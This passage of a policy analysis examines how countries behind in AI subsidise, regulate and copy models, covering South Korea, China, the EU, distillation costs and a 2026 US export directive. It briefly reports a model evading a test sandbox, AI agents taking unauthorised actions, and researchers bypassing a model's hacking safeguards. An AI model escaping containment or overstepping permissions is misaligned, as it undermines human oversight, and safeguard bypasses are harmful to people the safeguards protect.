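The government is responding by creating a market. On 15 December 2026 it plans to launch "AI for all", free chatbots from SK Telecom, KT and Kakao that also connect with government systems, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). KT and Kakao never competed in the model contest. The state is lending the three groups up to 512 B200 chips in 2026 and plans to cover running costs from 2027, according to *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026). At least half of each service's use must run on the group's own Korean-trained models, and at least another 30% on other Korean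 models. The government pays nothing towards the use of foreign models.

The ministry has said that the services reach 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones. It has not said which foreign models it used for comparison or how much of the result depended on the foreign share. KT's model also used almost four times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) as the typical model of its kind in the Artificial Analysis tests, and each token adds to the cost of providing free, unlimited use.

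The developers are aiming for 5 million monthly users, and Kakao promises 30 million by 2030, according to Báo Mới's *Dự án 'AI toàn dân'*. About 23 million South Koreans already use generative AI, 21 million of them on free versions, so the new chatbots will have to compete with products that are also free. The subsidy rules guarantee Korean models a share of the new services' use, so the number of people who return in January will be the first sign of whether anyone prefers them.

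India's models face less competition for some uses. Joshi describes rural patients who use Sarvam's system to get medical advice and book appointments over WhatsApp, in languages that the leading American models serve poorly. A model a year or two behind the frontier can do this work if it works well in the patient's language, but it would not help against the hacking abilities that alarmed officials in Seoul.

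## How trailing states regulate and supervise AI developers

A government can supervise an AI developer based in its country much as it supervises a bank. Officials can demand documents, visit the offices, delay a launch, fine the company or stop a foreign buyer from acquiring it. If a country has no developers, its government can act only when foreign models are sold or used there. It can set conditions for selling a model, decide whether public offices may buy it, test it, or regulate the local banks, hospitals and websites that use it.

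### Reaching a model built abroad

Conditions on selling AI models work only if the market is too valuable for developers to leave, which is true of the EU and probably not of Peru. Even the EU's conditions may not change the model itself, and Schwab and colleagues present two views on this. Christoph argues that developers can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for Europeans, because most of the expense is in building the model. Iradukunda argues that the EU's safety measures apply to the model, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. Iradukunda has the better case on safety testing, since a developer that fixes a fault before its European launch has little reason to sell the faulty version in Brazil. Documentation rules will probably affect only Europe.

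Government purchasing is a narrower tool. Japan's 2026 guideline applies only to suppliers that sell generative AI to the government. It makes them complete check sheets and calls for verification before release and after any major model update.

A state can test a closed model only if the developer agrees, but anyone can test an open-weight model. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a sealed-off test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

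Rules for AI users often come from a regulator that already has power over them. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is only guidance, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence.

### Registration and assessment in China

China hosts dozens of developers and has regulated them since 2022 through separate measures rather than a general AI law. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that these measures classify risk mainly by how much a system can shape political discourse, while European law starts from harm to individual rights.

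The oldest measure covers recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news feed or an online shop. Since March 2022, companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them and submit a self-assessment. The rule, quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, gave companies ten working days after launch to file.

Seven national authorities jointly issued China's rules for generative AI, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Under these rules, in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion must now pass a security assessment before the public can use it, and its developer must meet a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026).

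Developers prepare most of the evidence themselves. According to a guide for companies by Tech Jacks Solutions, a filing needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords to block and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a model that refuses everything would fail. A 2024 technical document that preceded the standard required models to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

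An app that merely calls an approved model only has to register with the local office of the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC added 133 full filings in September and October, or about two a day, so its reviewers probably rely heavily on what developers submit. Even so, the process usually takes two to five months, according to Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 records in *China’s AI Landscape*.

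Provinces competing for AI companies cannot offer them laxer laws. Jernite and colleagues point out that any local regulation that contradicts a national one is void.

### Content rules and labels

In China, generative AI services must follow "core socialist values", and their developers must use lawful training data. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in April 2023 would also have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final version, issued three months later, requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempts research and internal use.

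Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), China's rules cover model outputs more completely than any other country's, but they serve the state's control of content and leave individuals with little recourse.

Chinese authorities enforce the content rules. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reports that the CAC penalised accounts that used AI to impersonate public figures in advertising, and that police detained a man for using AI to invent a story about two officials facing punishment. A Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for developing an app that generated obscene material. Both appealed.

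### Ownership, exports and staff

Chinese officials also control who may own an AI company. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents and had moved to Singapore. The commerce ministry reviewed the sale, the planning commission (NDRC) led a security review, and the companies had to undo the deal.

The commerce and science ministries have since proposed a firmer legal basis for such decisions. Their draft of 16 October 2026 adds 40 technologies to China's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence before a foreigner could take control of a listed technology, and that moving its headquarters abroad would not exempt it. Exporters must already register such transfers while the ministries consider comments on the draft.

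China's draft export controls cover a large model if its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. In October, no released Chinese model met the compute threshold and only four met the size threshold. Models already public would be exempt, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. The commerce ministry says the aim is to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But licensing exports does nothing to make models safer in China, so protecting valuable technology looks like the stronger motive.

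Competition law governs mergers within China and now treats data and algorithms as sources of market power. There is less evidence about restrictions on AI staff. In early 2025 American newspapers reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI executives and researchers not to travel to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. No published rule covers either practice, so outsiders cannot tell how common they are.

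### What China barely checks

The registry records families of models rather than versions. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry despite differing considerably in ability, and that the registry does not cover internal use, military research or services abroad. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for a year without filing anything. Moonshot's Kimi family was already in the registry, so Kimi K3 probably needed no new filing before its launch.

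The assessment is also poorly suited to identifying dangerous models. The 31 risks it covers are mostly about political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights, and none is about helping someone build a biological weapon or an AI system escaping control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the mandatory assessment as a foundation for preparing for AI emergencies. It might be one if officials added tests of dangerous abilities.

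Chinese officials know about these risks. A safety framework released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 said that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In September 2026, a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for vigilance over models that break out of sandboxes and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

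Regulators have started to turn the warnings into rules for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final decision. A mandatory standard for agents is also in preparation. External safety assessments remain optional.

China may adopt a broader AI law. In November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said the commission was speeding up legislation to cover AI systems from development to use, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Wang said developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws.

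### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

The best survey of the distant followers is the August 2026 study of the twenty AI middle powers by Schwab and colleagues. Five researchers searched official gazettes and statute databases for rules on general-purpose AI. They tagged each provision with one or more of four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence, to distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had checked. A language model drafted 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each against the original text.

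The researchers found 101 laws, guidelines and strategies containing 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 provisions (22%) are legally binding, 44 of them in the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. South Africa has no relevant provisions, binding or not, because it withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

The weakness is clearest in testing. Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on testing, but only six of these provisions are binding. Ninety of the 136 allow companies or agencies to test their own systems. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

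Governments also prohibit uses of AI far more often than model abilities. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern uses and 24 concern abilities. One deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none with hacking ability. A ban on a use can be enforced only after someone has misused the model, whereas a regulator could test for an ability before release.

Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding testing duty on model developers, but in their section on testing they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as one. The abstract is probably closer to the truth, because Article 30 seems to be a request that companies try to get certified.

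The study also excludes defence and national security. Its twenty jurisdictions are a chosen sample, so the percentages do not apply to the world as a whole. The four areas come partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well. The counts show how much governments have written about AI, which is a poor guide to how strict they are.

The study's main limitation is that it covers texts, not practice. None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

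### Europe, South Korea, Japan and Britain

| | Duty on developers of general-purpose models | Who does the testing | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess risks, test and report serious incidents, usually above 10^25 training operations | Developer, with checks by the AI Office | AI Office can fine, restrict or withdraw |
| South Korea | Manage risks above 10^26 operations, if the model also meets two other conditions | Developer | Science ministry can order corrections |
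| Japan | Cooperate with the government | Suppliers and public buyers | None beyond advice |
| United Kingdom | None | AI Security Institute, by agreement | None |

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, mainly covers "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, and general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, followed in 2026. The duties on general-purpose models started on time in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

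The details of the EU AI Act are weak. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them but not to use outside testers. The most specific instructions are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it, and Meta refused to sign. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to extend the code to companies that didn't sign, and no official technical standard exists to replace it.

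South Korea's AI Basic Act sets its training-compute threshold at ten times the EU's. A model must also be state of the art and pose a serious risk before the duties apply. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max would both count as systemic-risk models in the EU, but neither would meet South Korea's threshold. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The act does not create a channel for reporting serious incidents, although the ministry was consulting on a notice that might add one.

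Japan's 2025 AI promotion law is mainly meant to encourage AI. It lets the government investigate serious abuses and give advice, but it contains no fines.

Britain has the most experienced evaluators of the four. Its AI Security Institute tests what models can do, whether their safeguards hold, and how much they help users cause harm. In July 2026 it reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. But it sees only what companies choose to submit or publish, and it cannot delay a release. Britain's twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI are all in laws about online safety and crime, and none applies to a model's developer.

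### Do trailing states regulate less or more?

Trailing states are often said to regulate lightly so as not to slow their own companies, and there is some evidence for this. Canada's voluntary code carries little weight, and an expert there said the government was reluctant to pass a general AI law because it wanted to commercialise the technology. China softened its 2023 draft rules, and the NDRC now promises transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under relaxed rules. Gaps in China's registry also help its companies. Registration can take up to five months, which would be a serious delay for a developer that is six to nine months behind, but an established developer can release a new version without registering again.

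The opposite claim is that states without strong developers regulate more, because rules are their only means of influence. Schwab and colleagues found some signs of this. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills in the sample, while countries with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary approaches. The researchers leave open whether a weak industry leads to stricter rules.

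None of the four bills has passed, and a government gives up little by proposing strict rules that are not yet law. Brazil's bill has been in the legislature for more than three years. Chile's closely follows the EU's act, so its strictness may come mostly from that law. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the Chilean bill at hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not pushed it forward.

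A third explanation, that governments tend to be strict when the burden falls on foreign companies, fits the enacted rules better than either claim. The EU postponed the rules that would mostly burden European manufacturers, banks and employers, and kept the ones that mostly burden American developers. South Korea set its threshold so high that its own models fall below it. A team in the national model contest could have reached about a seventh of that threshold using all the chips the state lent it in late 2026.

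This explanation rests on only two cases, and each could have an innocent reason. The technical standards for high-risk AI really were late, and a high threshold limits the rules to the few models most likely to be dangerous. The EU's lower threshold probably also covers some models from France's Mistral. The explanation also doesn't fit China, which applies its content rules to its own developers because of what the Party fears, regardless of which country leads in AI. The United States, for comparison, had no binding federal AI law in early 2026.

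### Ministries that promote and police

In most trailing states, the same ministry or department both supports AI companies and supervises them. South Korea's science ministry ran the model contest and enforces the AI Basic Act. India's electronics ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission and writes the country's rules for online platforms. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the department that funds the country's AI supercomputers, and the EU's AI Office is part of the Commission department that supports the gigafactories.

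The arrangement has practical advantages. Few governments can afford two sets of AI experts, and the ministry that hands out chips can attach conditions to them. South Korea could have required every contestant to pass tests of its model's hacking ability before receiving another 1,000 chips, which would have been quicker than passing a law. But none of the contest's four published scores was specifically for safety.

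The main danger is that one ministry both promotes an industry and supervises it. Japan's trade ministry promoted nuclear power and housed the nuclear safety agency until the Fukushima disaster of 2011, after which the government moved safety regulation to an independent body. The same ministry now subsidises Japan's AI developers and helps write their guidelines.

In China, the CAC polices content and has no large industrial budget to protect, while technical safety falls more to bodies that also promote the industry. The industry ministry helps to oversee the National AI Industry Investment Fund, as American Affairs notes. In August 2026 it also announced that China had drawn up nearly 200 AI standards and that several cities were setting up ethics reviews, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). The NDRC coordinates the promotion of AI and is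 also working on the law to supervise it.

This division may partly explain why China checks political content more thoroughly than dangerous abilities. The timing of the generative AI rules fits this explanation, since the NDRC became a signatory between the strict draft and the milder final version. But the CAC may have softened its draft anyway, because many companies and lawyers had criticised it. The NDRC can also be strict, as when its review ended the Manus sale, which would have enriched the founders and their investors. An agency whose job is to build a Chinese industry has much more reason to be strict about a company that might leave China than about one whose model might be unsafe.

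South Korea will probably face this conflict. Its frontier project is to have 10,000 chips, ten times as many as each contest team had in late 2026. Even if the new chips were no faster, six months of training could take a model past 10^26 operations. If the model also met the other two conditions, the science ministry would have to supervise a developer that it had chosen and the government partly owned.

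## How catching up in AI differs from catching up in industry

In Gerschenkron's account, latecomers to industry got modern technology by buying large, expensive plants. A country behind in AI can download a strong model for free, read papers on how its developers trained it, and train its own model on a foreign model's answers. But the frontier moves faster in AI than it did in steel or memory chips, and in June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two American models in a single evening. These differences change how much a trailing state gains from central control.

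### Downloading a model

The cheapest way to catch up is to use a model that somebody else has published. How close this brings a country to the frontier depends on the task. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can handle much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich.

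The gap is wider on hard tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM 5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers also compared Kimi K3 with closed models. One test used 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in web browsers. The best closed models exploited an average of 20 fully enough to run their own code, while Kimi K3 exploited none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them.

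A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does next, but the user has no right to the next version. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in July 2024, and the company later backed away from them. Alibaba has also leaned towards closed releases. China's draft export controls could add a legal obstacle for the largest models, even if the rules for open releases are looser.

### Copying methods

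Trailing developers can also copy ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether copying could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. This gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Some AI advances have been copied quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (trained to work through a problem before answering), several developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a rough guess.

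Copying a new AI method takes time. In Epoch AI's example, even a developer that understood a method immediately would need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. American companies also read the papers that Chinese companies publish, and a method that everyone can use does not narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

MiniMax and Zhipu use more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that followers cannot simply copy what worked and still need many experiments of their own. Epoch AI compared company accounts and found that MiniMax devoted a larger share to final training, as one would expect of a follower, but Zhipu did not. The comparison covered only three companies, so it does not settle much.

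### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's replies, copies what that model can do without revealing how its developer built it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses for these replies. They can serve as new training examples, show step-by-step reasoning, help clean existing data, or grade another model's attempts at a problem.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations of distillation. In February 2026 it alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In September it attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American security agencies named six Chinese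 companies in a public advisory the same month. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It had already accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates*.

The accusations do not show how much distillation helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the February exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly collected by MiniMax, far more than the roughly 20 billion that the American open model Olmo 3 used for the comparable part of its training. But Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, and does not think distillation was crucial to any of the three companies.

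CNAS argues that skilled companies in a cutthroat market would not run such campaigns if they did not pay off. That is true, but it does not show that the gains are large, because the campaigns are cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million, which could be worth paying for a modest improvement.

A more serious disagreement concerns the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for each correct solution. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, argues that the big gains now come from this stage, where a model has to learn from its own attempts. Distilled examples give it a useful start, but DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason without them. CNAS would reply that a stronger model can also grade the attempts,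 which matters for work that is hard to check, such as translating a large program into another language. Interconnects doubts that anyone could run such grading through thousands of scattered accounts.

Epoch AI takes a view between these positions, guessing that distillation lets a developer match broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. A model's size also limits how much it can learn this way. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 80%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

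Nobody can measure distillation's effect directly, because that would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. Anthropic may have started a rough experiment with its new safeguards, which it said in October left distillers with 90 to 99% less data. If distillation recovers half of the American lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. But a wider gap would be ambiguous evidence, because the supply of chips is tightening at the same time.

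A state that trails far behind in AI can distil without fake accounts by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and training its own model on the output, if the licence allows.

### What it costs to stay behind

Frontier models get more expensive every year, while any given level of ability gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that frontier costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Suppose the cost of a frontier training run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and better methods halve the compute needed for a fixed result every eight months.

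The cost of a frontier run grows 5.76-fold (2.4 × 2.4) over two years. In the same period, the compute needed to match a given model halves three times, so a developer can now match the frontier model of two years ago with an eighth of the original compute. If the price of compute stays the same, this costs 1/(5.76 × 8), or about 1/46, as much as a frontier run today. The table shows the same calculation for other time lags, assuming that a frontier run costs $500 million. CNAS says that current runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

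| Distance behind the frontier | Cost as a share of a frontier run today | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/2.6 | $192 million |
| 9 months | 1/4.2 | $119 million |
| 1 year | 1/6.8 | $74 million |
| 2 years | 1/46 | $11 million |
| 3 years | 1/313 | $1.6 million |

A university consortium could afford to be two years behind. Moving from two years behind to nine months behind multiplies the bill by eleven.

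The cost of staying two years behind also rises as the frontier advances, from $11 million to $26 million after one year and more than $860 million after five. A government that kept its budget at $11 million would fall about five and a half months further behind every year.

The example also gives a rough check on how much copying helps. On these trends, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 14 months behind. Epoch AI found an average Chinese lag of seven months, which is the lag these trends predict for a developer with about a third of the leader's compute. Copied methods and distillation could together explain this roughly threefold difference, but so could other factors, such as Chinese developers concentrating their compute on fewer models or training for the tests.

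These figures cover only the final training run. They exclude failed runs and experiments, which cost MiniMax and Zhipu more than their final runs did. They also exclude staff pay, which Epoch AI estimates at about $350,000 a year for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Running a model can cost more than training it. If each user needed only 20 cents of computing a month, serving the 5 million users South Korea wants for its free chatbots would cost $12 million a year, more than training a model two years behind.

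### Chips that age and models that help

A steel mill could stay useful for decades, but cloud companies typically write off their servers after five or six years. A government that buys 10,000 AI chips for $400 million loses about $80 million a year over five years, whether or not anybody uses them. Leaving them idle for the first year while a committee settles the rules would waste a fifth of the money. Delaying the purchase does less harm, since the same money will probably buy better chips later.

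Scarcity can slow a chip's loss of value, as it did for older H200 servers in China. An old chip still runs a finished model well, but it loses most of its usefulness for training at the frontier once rivals have moved to faster chips.

AI also helps to build AI, which has no close parallel in older industries. A developer can use its best model to write code, run experiments and check results for the next one. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Followers can do this too, and CNAS notes that MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped in its own training. But the leader has a better model and more chips to run copies of it.

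### From chip controls to model controls

Export controls can cut off a trailing state's cheap routes to the frontier. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It later extended the restrictions to countries that might pass the chips on to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that sorted countries into three tiers, gave 18 close allies the best access and, for the first time, controlled exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

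Chip controls work slowly because a country keeps the chips it already has and can smuggle in more, rent chips abroad or use chips more efficiently. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) therefore concludes that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. As an example of more efficient use, Chan's written testimony to a congressional committee describes Moonshot training a model to work with very low-precision numbers, which makes it much cheaper to run.

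Controls on software have a poorer record. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely abandoned the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski expect open-weight models to cause the same difficulty. Closed models avoid it because customers never hold a copy.

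### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was for selected partners working on cyber defence and had fewer safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

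The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic said that weaker models, including its own and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim about other models was specific enough for outsiders to check.

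Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets officials require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that neither had been used before to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

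It was also unclear whether using a model counted as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department might argue from distillation, since enough of a model's answers can transfer some of its abilities. It finds the argument weak because export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority plausible and the facts unclear. On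 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

Three days later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users around the world regained Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research.

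Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the 18-day shutdown happened because there was no standard process for judging a model's risks and no milder remedy. This seems right, since a government with a testing procedure could have asked for the new filter first.

### How other governments reacted

European politicians reacted quickly. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

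The cut-off dominated the AI discussion at the G7 summit the following week. President Macron welcomed the US recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026). He also looked for a way to get American models to Europeans through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026).

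Few of these reactions came with a budget. The EU's technology sovereignty package envisages €422 billion of investment over a decade, but it came out on 3 June, before the cut-off, and the Commission had not decided how to finance it. Some customers may have turned to Chinese models. CEPA, an American think tank, argues that the ban made open-weight models more attractive because no government can suddenly withdraw them.

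Some people in Europe did not accept the phrase "kill switch". Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the directive was a response, justified or not, to a security problem, and not a deliberate move against allies. Once Anthropic complied, the directive shut out Americans too. But European users, such as a hospital in Lyon, lose the same service whatever Washington's motive.

### GPS and Galileo

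The closest precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the mere possibility of denial makes even allies duplicate a service, because they can never fully trust a promise to keep it running.

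Galileo also shows how the risk of being denied a technology can push a project towards the state. The EU wanted private companies to help pay for it, but the negotiations collapsed in 2007 and European taxpayers took over. Companies had little reason to build a rival to a free American signal, while governments wanted one in case they lost access to it.

The comparison between Galileo and a national AI model is weaker on timing and the cost of adding users. European governments approved Galileo in 2002, and it began its first services in December 2016. The delay did little harm because satellite positioning was as useful in 2016 as in 2002. An AI model that took 14 years would be obsolete on delivery. Galileo can serve another million users at no extra cost, whereas a national AI model needs more chips for them.

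Trailing states may do better to copy Galileo's purpose as a backup than its ambition. Phones today use Galileo and GPS together, so their owners can still navigate if they lose one. Similarly, a state that loses access to American models could fall back on a published model running on its own machines.

### When central direction helps

Large, indivisible investments are a reason for central direction, as South Korea's contestants recognised when they asked the government to pool resources. But cost trends in AI count against Gerschenkron's view that the most backward countries need the state most, because the target costs less the further behind a country is willing to stay. A company or a university might find the money to stay two years behind, but outside the United States and China, probably only a government could find enough to stay six months behind.

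The denial of inputs is a better argument for state involvement, because a state can ration scarce chips and negotiate for more. The June directive extended this argument from chips to models, because access to Mythos 5 depended on Washington's approval. A Finnish start-up would struggle to get onto a list of trusted partners without its government's help.

The speed of change in AI makes central direction difficult. In the two years that a ministry might spend on a plan, a budget and a tender, the cost of a frontier training run rises almost sixfold and the methods change. Officials can fund things that stay useful for longer, such as power lines and training for researchers, and leave the choice of model to others.

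Uncertainty about which ideas and teams will succeed is another reason for caution. Before late 2024 few officials would have backed reasoning models, and before 2025 few would have picked a hedge fund's research arm to become China's best-known AI developer. Having several competing teams makes it more likely that one of them is working on the right idea.

AI models that anyone can download for free weaken the case for protecting national champions. In an economic model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a country far from the frontier gains from backing incumbents because only large firms can afford the equipment that carries foreign technology. If a small team can download that technology, backing incumbents no longer helps a country imitate, and it still slows innovation. Selecting firms through open competition is then better however far the country is from the frontier. Running and improving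 the downloaded models takes chips, so a government may still have reason to provide those, as India does, without choosing who succeeds.

Published methods give officials more evidence about what worked elsewhere, which is a reason to centralise according to the theory of the firm. This probably matters more for adopting AI in hospitals or tax offices, where a ministry can study dozens of earlier attempts, than for building frontier models.

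### Whether a lead can be permanent

Some analysts think the leader could pass a threshold beyond which others can't catch up, because AI can help to build better AI. If the company with the best model and the most chips also makes the fastest research progress, its lead grows, which speeds up its research further. The leader could also keep its strongest models private, so that others could no longer distil them. CNAS warns that such a threshold is close. Tang Jie, who co-founded Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

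The opposing case is that trailing states can catch up because knowledge spreads and growth runs into limits. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar case against lasting American control. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model a country's AI growth as an S-shaped curve that flattens when chips, electricity, water or skilled workers run short. They present this as a hypothesis and have not yet fitted it to data. If the leader hit these limits first, followers would have time to narrow the gap.

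The evidence so far does not strongly support either side. The American lead over China did not widen sharply between 2023 and 2025, but AI was not yet doing much of the research then. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is uncertain about what happens later, since China may by then make far more chips.

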